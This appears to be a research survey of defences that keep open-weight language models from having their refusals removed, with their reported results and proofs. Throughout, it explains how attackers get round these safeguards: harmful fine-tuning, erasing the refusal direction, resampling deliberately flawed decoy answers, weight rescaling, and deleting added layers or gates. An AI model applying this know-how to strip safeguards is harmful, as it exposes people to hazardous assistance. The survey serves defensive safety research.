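TAR did much less to preserve refusals. In this version, the outer loss measures whether the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The defense also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

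### Defences that disrupt activations

Two other defences act on activations without simulating an attack during training. RepNoise, described in *Representation Noising* (2024), trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer. This is meant to remove the information that an attacker's fine-tuning would build on. Its threat model covers only fine-tuning, not pruning or other direct edits to the weights. According to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, its designers reported that the defended Llama-2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

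Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, push a model's activations for harmful inputs to a right angle with those of the original model, so that the rest of the network can't use them normally. They defend against harmful prompts, and their threat model excludes attackers who change the weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by circuit breakers, harmful requests succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The figure for RepNoise was 74.5%, on an older model.

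### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise on the models their designers had released. They first repeated attacks from the original papers five times each with the original code, changing only the random order of the training examples.

A retest of TAR covered three attacks on biosecurity knowledge, each run five times. In the original paper, two of these had failed completely and the third had partly succeeded, with accuracy of about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attack exceeded 60% accuracy, close to the undefended model. RepNoise's designers had not shuffled the fine-tuning data in their tests. With shuffling, at two of the three training strengths, the most harmful of five runs was about as harmful as an undefended model under the same attack. The originally reported figures fell within the range of the new ones, so both original papers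 had described real runs. But an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result, so a defence that usually works offers little protection.

Tamirisa and colleagues then found a reason for part of the discrepancy. A software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks used the data in the same orders as the simulated attacks during training. They also found hazardous material in the supposedly harmless data and retrained the models without it. They had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the first version of their paper. In the corrected version, they claim resistance to attacks of 500 steps and report that results at 1,000 steps depend on the order of the data.

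RepNoise's results also depend on the random seed, so a single run is weak evidence of how well it works. *Representation Noising* acknowledges that the defence is very sensitive to its settings. At the same training strength, it survived three passes through the attack data with one seed and failed within a single pass with another. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, ran one attack on RepNoise with three seeds and got harmfulness scores of 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2 out of 100.

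Qi and colleagues also found problems that had nothing to do with chance:

- Fine-tuning with LoRA largely broke TAR. The original paper had reported this too, but LoRA made up only 2 of its 28 attacks and barely moved the average.
- The first released TAR model scored at chance on WMDP in the standard format and above 45% when the testers put the same questions as a chat and read its full answers. A later version fixed this, but reacted badly to harmless biology questions as well.
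- Part of TAR's protection came from a burst of very large gradients at the start of an attack, which damaged the model. An attack that avoided the burst recovered most of the knowledge every time.

In their most informative experiment, they fine-tuned the TAR model only on harmless text that its designers had meant it to retain, and it recovered most of its hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore most of its tendency to answer harmful questions. None of this data contained the protected knowledge, so both defences had made that knowledge harder to access without removing it.

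### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

TAR tries to stop an attacker's training from making progress. SEAM lets it go ahead but tries to make it ruin the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, start from two gradients: g_a, computed on harmful examples, and g_b, computed on harmless ones. An attacker who takes one small step on harmful data moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_a. To a first approximation, the loss on harmless tasks changes by

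−η g_a · g_b = −η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_a, g_b).

If the gradients point the same way, the cosine is positive and the attacker's step improves the model at harmless tasks too. If they point in opposite directions, the cosine is negative and every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the cosine downwards, as one of three terms:

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α L_up(θ) + β cos(g_a(θ), g_b(θ)).

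L_ul is the loss on harmful answers with its sign reversed. It moves the model further from those answers, so an attacker needs more steps to restore them and damages the model more in the process. In practice, the designers take a logarithm to keep this term from overwhelming the others. L_up is the loss on refusals, and it keeps the model stable. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, attacks no longer harmed the model's general ability. Leaving out L_up made the model nearly useless even before an attack.

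Minimising the cosine requires the gradient of a gradient. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of second derivatives would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM avoids computing this table by shifting the weights a small distance ε, computing the ordinary gradients again and dividing the change in the gradients by ε. Wang and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, but a very small ε causes rounding problems.

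SEAM lowered Llama-2-7b's average accuracy on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on kinds of harm that SEAM's training had left out. Under the strongest attack, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 77.5% and its general ability stayed at 48.9%. The SEAM model's harmfulness score was 0% and its general ability fell to 26.6%, about what guessing would achieve on some of the tests. Under the gentlest attack, however, the SEAM model's harmfulness score reached 11.7% and its general ability stayed at 49.7%. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when harmfulness exceeds 10% and ability stays above 30%, so this attack narrowly succeeded by their rule.

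In SEAM's threat model, the attacker has full access to the weights and can use any training method, which is more freedom than most threat models allow. Wang and colleagues still assume that the attacker trains on harmful examples. They tried several attacks adapted to their defence, but left for future work attacks that optimise for a harmful task while preserving the model's ability. They did not test very large models.

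### Attacks that involve no training

SEAM's protection takes effect when an attacker trains the model using gradients computed on harmful data. Erasing the refusal direction from the weights doesn't use those gradients, so it doesn't trigger the protection. Kuo and colleagues tried this attack in May 2026 on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained with SEAM and TAR. They used BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions, and two similar sets, AdvBench and HarmBench.

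The attack raised the share of BeaverTails prompts that the SEAM model answered harmfully from 2% to 73%. After the attack, the model also answered 96% of AdvBench prompts and 93% of HarmBench prompts harmfully. These figures again count the best of 96 versions of the edit, but a single version, chosen in advance on separate prompts, produced harmful answers to 58% of BeaverTails prompts. The model remained usable after the edit, with its MMLU score falling from 63.0% to 61.5%.

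TAR did better, at 26% of BeaverTails prompts, up from 5%. There are reasons to discount this result. The TAR model scored only 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, and a model that has lost that much ability may write fewer usable answers. The paper also gives two different figures for TAR on HarmBench, 33% and 77%. In a separate experiment on the same Llama model, the edit succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails prompts despite TAR. On the other hand, these were refusal versions of TAR, which its designers never claimed were strong, and Kuo and colleagues simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps during training, while the original used 64.

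The proposed remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), rehearses the edit during training. At each step, the developer computes the refusal direction in every layer and finds the layer where erasing it makes harmful answers most likely. The developer then measures the edited model's loss on harmful answers and adjusts the original weights to raise that loss, while a second loss term trains the unedited model to keep refusing. ART can be added to other defences. The table gives the percentage of BeaverTails prompts on which each attack succeeded.

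| Model and defence | Refusal edit | Refusal edit, with ART | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, none | 93 | 49 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B, SEAM | 80 | 64 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B, TAR | 76 | 55 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 99 | 65 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SEAM | 98 | 78 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAR | 83 | 67 | 50.4 | 43.0 |

Despite these gains, attacks still work on half to three-quarters of prompts. ART alone does nothing against fine-tuning, the attack that SEAM and TAR were built to resist. It also made the otherwise undefended Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which tests another self-destructive model among others, concludes more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations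 for much less than the cost of training it.

### Longer rehearsals

One possible explanation for these failures is that the simulated attacks used in training were too short. Booster, a defence from 2024, simulates a single step of harmful training and looks for weights that are insensitive to it. Wang and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful and harmless data lie further apart in a Booster model than in an undefended one. They think this explains why Booster helps when someone mixes a few harmful examples into a large harmless file. Booster was designed for roughly that kind of attacker, a customer of a fine-tuning service, and not for people who retrain every weight on harmful data. In the fine-tuning test by Kuo and colleagues, attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time against Booster and 76.6% with no defence.

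TAR's 64 steps are a better rehearsal, but each adjustment of the original weights requires a new simulated attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from June, reduces this cost by using each simulated attack many times. Its method, PATCHER, attacks a copy of the model for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 steps it trains the original model to minimise

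α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ),

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and α is 0.5. The first part asks for safe answers after the attack and the second for safe answers before it. The cycle then starts again with a new attack, 15 times in all.

The paper supports the design with a bound on σ, the relative error in the direction of the defender's training step. If the rehearsal lasts T_train steps and the real attack T_test, then for a small step size η

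σ ≤ η [ M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train) ] + O(η²).

M₋ and M₊ measure how sharply the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits the ratio between those gradients. The second term disappears when the rehearsal is as long as the attack. Using the same δ for k steps then adds about η² M₋ M₊ T k, where T is the length of both the rehearsal and the attack. This is small because η is squared. Both results assume that the defender rehearses with the attacker's data.

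The main test attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Afterwards, the PATCHER model answered 18.2% of AdvBench requests harmfully, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training and 57.4% for Booster. TAR did worse than no special defence, at 91.2%, though the researchers who tested it were proposing a rival method. PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for TAR.

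PATCHER's advantage shrank when the attack data was unfamiliar. With one such dataset, harmful answers on AdvBench rose to 71.4%, close to the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and extending rehearsals beyond 300 steps brought diminishing gains. PATCHER therefore helps most against an attacker who has little data, of a kind the developer foresaw. Its threat model covers only fine-tuning on harmful examples, not edits like those that defeated SEAM.

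### Giving the attacker unreliable answers

The most unusual defence is designed to work after an attacker has removed the model's refusals. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, trains a model to refuse hazardous requests as usual, but to give fluent, confident and wrong answers once someone has erased its refusal direction. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong can't safely rely on any of them. Testing a false chemical or biological procedure takes time and money, so the altered model is much less useful to the attacker.

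The training again simulates the attack, which here is the refusal edit. Write A(θ) for the edited version of a model θ, and π for a model's probabilities. The first stage minimises

E[ −log π_A(θ)(d | x) ] + E[ −log π_θ(r | x) ] + 2 E[ KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ₀) ].

The first term trains the edited model to answer a hazardous request x with a prepared decoy d, in which one essential detail is false. The second trains the unedited model to give its usual refusal r. The third keeps it close to the original model θ₀ on harmless requests. In the second stage, the developer attacks the current model, samples 16 answers to each request and has another model judge them. The developer then uses further training to favour the flawed answers over the usable ones.

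Russinovich first tested whether behaviour can depend on an attack in this way by using a harmless marker phrase in place of the decoys. After training under the simulated edit, Qwen3-14B produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before a real edit and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training on the same phrase, the rates were 78.31% before the edit and 0.14% after it.

Seven of the eight models in the main test met the criteria Russinovich had set in advance. After a new attack on each, between 51% and 90% of a model's answers to unfamiliar hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same kind of attack. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20%. The behaviour also survived an attack by reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen3-14B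 for compliance. The model then scored well on compliance, but over half of its answers were still fatally flawed.

Asking the same question many times is a more serious problem. If the errors vary from answer to answer while the correct details stay the same, an attacker can collect many answers and keep the details that recur. With 64 answers per request, this reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B, 25% on gemma-4-31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. These percentages come from only 24 requests per model, but the result for Qwen3.5-27B means that its defence mostly fails against an attacker willing to ask many times. An attacker who could also check every detail, but not supply missing ones, got a correct procedure from Qwen3-14B for 41.7% of requests.

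Russinovich explicitly excludes several attackers. The defence does nothing against prompts that trick the unedited model. It doesn't cover anyone who has an independent source of correct hazardous information, or who fine-tunes the model on verified examples of it. It can also protect only new releases, because an attacker can use the original model if it is already public.

False answers can also be dangerous. A chemical procedure that fails to make a weapon could still injure whoever tries it, and Russinovich writes that safe deployment would need closer supervision of the decoys than the experiments provided. The decoys would also deceive people who remove refusals for legitimate reasons, such as police simulating an attack, because they would have no way to know which answers the developer had made false.

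## Slowing an attacker's training, and what can be proved about it

Researchers tested the defences above by attacking them, which can't rule out an attack that nobody tried. A proof could do so for a certain kind of attack by showing that every attack of that kind needs at least some number of training steps. Work towards such a proof in 2025 and 2026 produced several ways to slow an attacker down, but no guarantee that covers an attacker who alters the model before training it.

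### Recovery time and certificates

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a paper from October, define what such a proof would have to establish. The recovery time of a model is the number of training steps an attack needs to bring its loss on the forbidden task down to a chosen level ε:

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε.

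Here θ is the released weights, θ_t is the weights after t steps of the attack, and A is the attack, defined by which weights it trains, its training rule and its step size. E is the average over random factors, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never reaches ε, the recovery time is infinite.

A certificate is a number B, calculated from some property of the released model, that satisfies

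B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in a named family.

If the family contains a single attack, the certificate covers only that attack, and even changing the step size makes it a different attack. In an earlier paper from February, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a TAR model on biosecurity questions, with a target of 60% correct answers. With the smallest step size they tried, the model was still at 31% after 510 steps. It reached 60% in 126 steps when the step size was five times as large, and in 66 steps when it was 30 times as large. A lower bound of 500 steps therefore holds for the first attack but is far too high for the family of three.

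Even a certificate for a large family does not rule out every attack. Recovery time is defined by the average loss, so a lucky run can be faster. It also counts only training steps, so it misses attacks that need no training, such as erasing a refusal direction.

### How the shape of the loss sets the pace

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and its loss on the forbidden task is ½(θ − 1)². The developer releases it at θ = 0, where the loss is 0.5. The gradient is θ − 1, so a training step of size γ multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by (1 − γ), and the loss by (1 − γ)². The recovery time is

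τ = log(0.5/ε) / (−2 log(1 − γ)), rounded up.

To bring the loss from 0.5 to 0.005, an attacker needs 22 steps at γ = 0.1 and 230 at γ = 0.01. The starting loss matters much less. Even if the developer could raise it a hundredfold, to 50, the attacker would need only 44 steps at γ = 0.1 instead of 22. A defence that only raises the starting loss therefore adds few steps to the attacker's training.

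With one weight, the attacker could choose γ = 1 and finish in one step. With many weights this usually isn't possible, because the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. If σ_max is the steepest curvature, plain gradient descent with a step size above 2/σ_max overshoots the minimum by more at each step. With a safe step size of 1/σ_max, the distance to the minimum along the gentlest direction, with curvature σ_min, is multiplied by 1 − σ_min/σ_max at each step. The ratio κ = σ_max/σ_min is called the condition number. Along that direction, κ = 10 gives the 22-step attack above and κ = 100 gives the 230-step one.

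This suggests defending a model by making κ large for harmful training and keeping it small for everything else. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as immunised if its internal features make κ much larger on the harmful task than it would be on the raw data, make it no larger on the harmless task, and still allow good performance on the harmless task. The theory covers linear models, and an attacker who trains only a new final layer. It also shows that if the harmful and harmless data vary most along the same directions, in the same order, immunisation is impossible because no set of features can slow training on the harmful task without slowing it on the harmless one.

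Their argument that a large κ slows the attacker rests on a standard result,

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖w_0 − w*‖²,

where w* is the attacker's goal. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out the flaw. The formula puts a ceiling on the distance left after t steps. With a large κ the ceiling comes down slowly, but the distance itself may shrink much faster. A certificate needs a floor. The paper proves one, which for step sizes η below 1/(κσ_max) is

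L(θ_{t+1}) − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{t+1} (L(θ_0) − L*) − (η/2)(1 − σ_min η/2) Σ_{i≤t} (1 − 1/κ)^{t−i} ‖∇L(θ_i)‖².

L* is the lowest loss the attacker could reach. The first part falls slowly when κ is large. The second part subtracts more when the gradients along the way are large, so a steep loss can fall quickly even when κ is large. To keep the floor high, a defender needs a large κ and small gradients, so the loss surface must be nearly flat where the attack takes place.

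The defence built on this result, BECON, adds two goals to ordinary safety training. It penalises the model if one small step on harmful data would greatly lower the harmful loss, and it increases κ using low-compute estimates of the largest and smallest curvature. In a test on Llama-2-7B with a fine-tuning file that was one-fifth harmful, the harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 23.9% with ordinary safety training. Increasing κ alone lowered it to 20.1%, the penalty alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. These results fit the theory well and suggest that the earlier emphasis on κ was misplaced.

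BECON mainly delayed an attacker who holds the weights and trains only on harmful examples. The table gives harmfulness scores in per cent.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

After 100 passes, the three defences were within about three points of each other. Larger steps had a similar effect, and the paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode under continued training. BECON also made Llama-2 somewhat less capable, lowering its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%.

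The floor is also not proven for language models. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point and an attacker who uses the whole dataset at every step. It also assumes that the gradients stay small at every point the attacker passes through, but BECON flattens the loss only around the released weights.

### Spectral deformation

In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues tried to raise curvature so far that training would break down. They rejected two other ways to slow an attacker. The first was to trap the attacker at a bad local minimum, where the loss is high but every small step raises it further. Such points are rare in large networks and hard to find, and adding a little noise to training gets an attacker out of them. The second was to move the weights further from the attacker's goal, but a pretrained model is already close to doing almost any task.

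Curvature is easier to control because it depends on the weights in a known way. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues show that parts of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, are products of three matrices, P·W·Q, with one of the model's own weight matrices W in the middle. They prove that the Hessian's largest singular value satisfies

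σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σ_r(P) · σ₁(W) · σ_s(Q) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix, σ_r and σ_s are the r-th and s-th largest for any choice of r and s, and the angles φ measure how well the directions of the three matrices line up. Unless they are badly misaligned, enlarging σ₁(W) enlarges the curvature.

Spectral deformation (SpecDef) multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a huge factor α and adds a layer after each matrix to undo the scaling, so the model's outputs stay the same. For example, if a model multiplies its input by 2, SpecDef might replace that weight with two weights, 2,000,000 followed by 0.000001. The product is still 2, but if a training step raises the small weight by 0.001, the model multiplies its input by 2,002. An attacker has to take smaller steps to avoid this, and at some point the steps become too small to change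 the model at all.

Deforming ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took under 15 seconds. Rosati and colleagues set α to 10,000 in five layers of a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other researchers' methods had removed biosecurity knowledge, then tried to restore the knowledge by training with five step sizes. In every run, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled within about ten steps, which they count as ruining the model. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions never rose above chance. Ten earlier defences all failed the same tests once the step size was large enough. Before an attack, the deformed model was as capable as the original, with MMLU scores within a point even at an α of one billion. Three training methods that adjust for curvature also failed against the defence, though one of them, Muon, worked at an α of 1,000.

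A deformation that is too small can help the attacker, because larger gradients make training faster as long as it stays stable. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests. With the smallest step size, the undefended model took 293 steps to reach their target of 60%. With α at 1,000, runs ended after 33 steps on average with a mean score of 67%, although at least one run ruined the model. In this test, α had to be a million before every run failed.

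The same paper proves that the method can't stop a determined attacker. Under fairly mild assumptions, such as inputs of limited size, a defender can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. The attacker can then replace each matrix with a chain of k matrices. If M is the largest singular value in a model with n layers, this reduces it to M^{1/k} and adds at most (k − 1)n layers. If M is a million, chains of three reduce it to 100. If the defender raises M a millionfold, to a trillion, the attacker needs chains of six to get back to 100, and the resulting model is only twice as large as with chains of three.

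Experiments agreed with the theorem. When Rosati and colleagues deformed a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one extra layer was enough to undo an α of 100,000, and three were enough for a billion. When they deformed every layer of a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker needed roughly four to ten times as many parameters as the deformed model had, and each training step took up to 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This is a nuisance for the attacker and could be expensive for a very large model. But Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognises the added layers can cancel them with almost no effort.

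Rosati and colleagues distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and security, where someone is. They recommend SpecDef only for safety, for example to stop a business from accidentally removing a model's refusals. But SpecDef blocks harmless training as thoroughly as harmful training, so the business can't fine-tune the model at all. The deformed model also broke down when the researchers quantised it, so an honest user couldn't easily make a smaller copy.

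### A layer that blocks harmful gradients

A more selective defence would block training only on harmful examples. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a gate after the model's last main layer. During training, gradients normally travel backwards from the output through every layer. If an example looks harmful, the gate stops its gradients, so the layers before the gate learn nothing from that example.

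To build the gate, the developer runs a set of harmful examples through the model and records the activations h that reach this point. The developer then finds directions in which these activations have no component, or almost none, and builds from them a fixed matrix W for which hW is close to zero on harmful examples. A special layer multiplies each activation by a single number:

y = s·h, where s = hWhᵀ.

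Every term in the gradient of this layer contains hW, so the gradient almost disappears when an example is harmful. The layer also scales the activations h by a factor s, which would spoil the model's answers, so a second component undoes the scaling. Since the layer's output y satisfies yWyᵀ = s²·hWhᵀ = s³, the second component takes the cube root to find s, then divides y by s to recover h. In tests on ordinary text, the model with both components always chose the same next token as the original.

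A layer followed by its exact inverse leaves its input unchanged, and by the chain rule it also passes gradients back unchanged, because the inverse amplifies them by as much as the layer shrinks them. Wherever the inverse is exact, something else must therefore block the gradients. Huang and colleagues add a rule that sets the gradient to zero whenever ‖hW‖/‖h‖ falls below a threshold. This rule is part of the training program, which the attacker runs.

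The defence therefore depends on an assumption that Huang and colleagues state openly. They study a release in which most weights are open but the provider has protected a small part by freezing it, encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring layers. They exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain that part, arguing that this would take many more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. There is little reason to believe this of a normal open-weight release, where an attacker can delete the gate and its inverse together without changing the model's answers. Huang and colleagues have made a preliminary attempt to fuse the inverse with a neighbouring layer, but they don't present it as a finished protection.

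The results look perfect if the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples from each of three collections. The figures are percentages, and the last column shows the share of harmless examples that the gate let through.

| Model | Collection | Harmful answers before attack | After attack, no defence | After attack, with gate | Harmless examples let through |
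|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench | 4 | 55 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 5 | 29 | 5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | BeaverTails | 7 | 21.5 | 7 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 1 | 74 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 4 | 37 | 4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 3.5 | 78 | 3.5 | 69 |

The rates didn't change because the training did little to push the weights to change. Huang and colleagues had set the threshold so that it blocked every harmful example in the developer's collection, which included the attacker's examples, whereas real attackers choose their own data. In a separate test, they continued training Qwen3-14B on data unlike what they had used to set the threshold. The gate kept working with small steps, but with the largest of three step sizes it went from blocking all the harmful examples to blocking none.

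The method also works less well with large collections of harmful examples, because the more examples the developer includes, the fewer directions remain that none of them use. The exact version ran out of such directions after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and the collection. On Qwen3-14B, an approximate version let all harmless examples through when built from about 200 harmful ones, but only a little over 60% when built from 500.

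### Identical models that train at different speeds

SpecDef works because two models can give the same answers and still respond very differently to training. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues show that this fact also works against the defender, and their result applies to many possible certificates at once.

A model with two weights that outputs a·b·x will output x whether a = b = 1 or a = 10 and b = 0.1. Under squared loss, a small training step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b². This sum is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second, so at the same step size the model starts learning about 50 times as fast with the second pair. Language models can also be rescaled without changing their output. Their attention layers compare tokens by multiplying numbers called queries by others called keys, so doubling every query and halving every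 key leaves the output the same.

The general calculation takes two lines. Let R be an invertible matrix that rescales the weights without changing the loss, so that L(Rθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives ∇L(Rθ) = R⁻ᵀ∇L(θ). Now run gradient descent on the rescaled weights and multiply each step by R⁻¹ to translate it back into the original ones. The result is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η R⁻¹R⁻ᵀ ∇L(θ_t).

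Training the rescaled model is thus the same as training the original with a different step size in each direction. An attacker who picks a good R can speed up training in the directions where it was slow. This exact formula holds for plain gradient descent, and other training methods need their own analysis.

The theorem follows almost at once. Suppose a developer calculates a certificate B from some property m(θ) of the released model, and rescaling doesn't change that property. Then for any fixed attack A,

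B(m(θ)) ≤ the smallest value of τ(Rθ; A) over all rescalings R that preserve the model's outputs.

The proof is that m is the same for every rescaled version, so B is too. If the certificate is valid, B can't exceed the recovery time of any version, including the fastest.

The theorem applies to many natural measures. Rescaling preserves every answer a model gives, so it also preserves the model's refusal rate and its score on any test of dangerous knowledge. Rosati and colleagues were mainly interested in mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when they are independent. The theorem applies here too, so even if a model's outputs contain no information about the forbidden answers, that does not guarantee that an attacker will need a lot of training.

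A small example shows the limit of using mutual information alone. Suppose the input x is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs a·x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 takes a to 1 and makes the model always right. A certificate that relies only on mutual information and allows this attack therefore cannot guarantee that an attacker will need more than one step.

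Rosati and colleagues saw the same effect in small real networks. In a single run on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model from 2019, they removed the model's ability to tell two news topics apart. Retraining it took 280 steps, but only 25 after a rescaling that left its outputs unchanged. They also report that rescaling nearly closed the gap in training accuracy between a larger model trained on filtered data and one trained on unfiltered data.

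In another experiment, they attached a small classifier to a frozen language model and released it in 14 versions that differed only in the scale of one internal matrix. All 14 gave identical outputs, which contained no information about the correct labels. At full scale, the classifier typically reached 70% accuracy after one training step. At 5% of full scale it took 51 steps, at 2% it took 306, and at 1.5% it had not reached 70% after 500. The mathematics of this classifier is simple enough to show that, at any scale above zero, an attacker can recover the one-step result by choosing a larger step size. From the step counts alone, a developer could have reported the 1.5% version as highly resistant.

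A developer could instead base a certificate on something that rescaling does change, such as curvature. The theorem would not apply to that certificate, but the attacker could still rescale the model before starting to train. If the family of attacks includes such preparation, the certificate again has to hold for the fastest-training version of the model the attacker can reach. The definition of recovery time doesn't count the work of preparation, so a rule that relied on certificates would have to state it separately. For the attention rescaling, that work is a single pass over two sets of weights, with no data and no training.

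The theorem does not rule out that every version of some model is slow to train. Proving this would require a bound on the attacker's progress along every path the allowed attacks could take, even as the model's features and the shape of its loss change. Rosati and colleagues prove a bound in the opposite direction, a number of steps sufficient for the attacker to succeed under certain conditions, and leave the defender's bound as an open problem. In February they had already suggested looking outside training dynamics, at hardware that checks what software it is running or at encryption that allows only certain computations. Either would protect a model by restricting what users can do with the weights, which is hard to reconcile with an open-weight release.

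## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

The defences described so far mostly leave dangerous knowledge in a model and try to keep attackers from using it. A developer can instead try to release a model that lacks the knowledge, so that an attacker has to supply it. The three main methods are filtering the subject out of the pretraining data, training it out of a finished model (unlearning), and training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one. Filtering and imitation have withstood retraining much better than unlearning alone, but an experiment from October 2026 casts doubt on how much of filtering's advantage would remain against a better-prepared attacker.

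### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. They filtered the data for some models to keep out the biosecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion included more scientific text and more instruction examples.

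Their filter has up to two stages. The first flags every document that contains at least two of 6,178 terms, which a language model collected from papers on the subject. In tests this caught 98% of the relevant documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless, which isn't surprising because the list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". In the second stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and puts the harmless ones back. The strong filter skips this check and removes 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. The weak filter uses the check only in the final phase, where it removes 5.0%. Even with the check in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

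A model can do well on WMDP without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biosecurity questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could all answer them from the options alone. In a second format, they never showed the model the four options together and instead checked which one it assigned the highest probability. The table gives percentages, and guessing would score 25% in either format.

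| Model | Biosecurity, options shown | Biosecurity, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, and they lost little or no general ability. But all three are weak by current standards, so the result may not hold for a model that can work out facts missing from its training data.

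The attack used 305 million tokens of harmful text from 24,453 scientific papers, far more than earlier studies had used, and ran for 10,000 training steps. They included papers that the WMDP question-writers had worked from. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that trained the models, reports that every model's score rose but that the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. A model protected by circuit breakers reached the unfiltered model's score after a little of this training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

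EleutherAI claims only that filtered models resist fine-tuning, and does not expect them to withstand unlimited good training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data is harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise.

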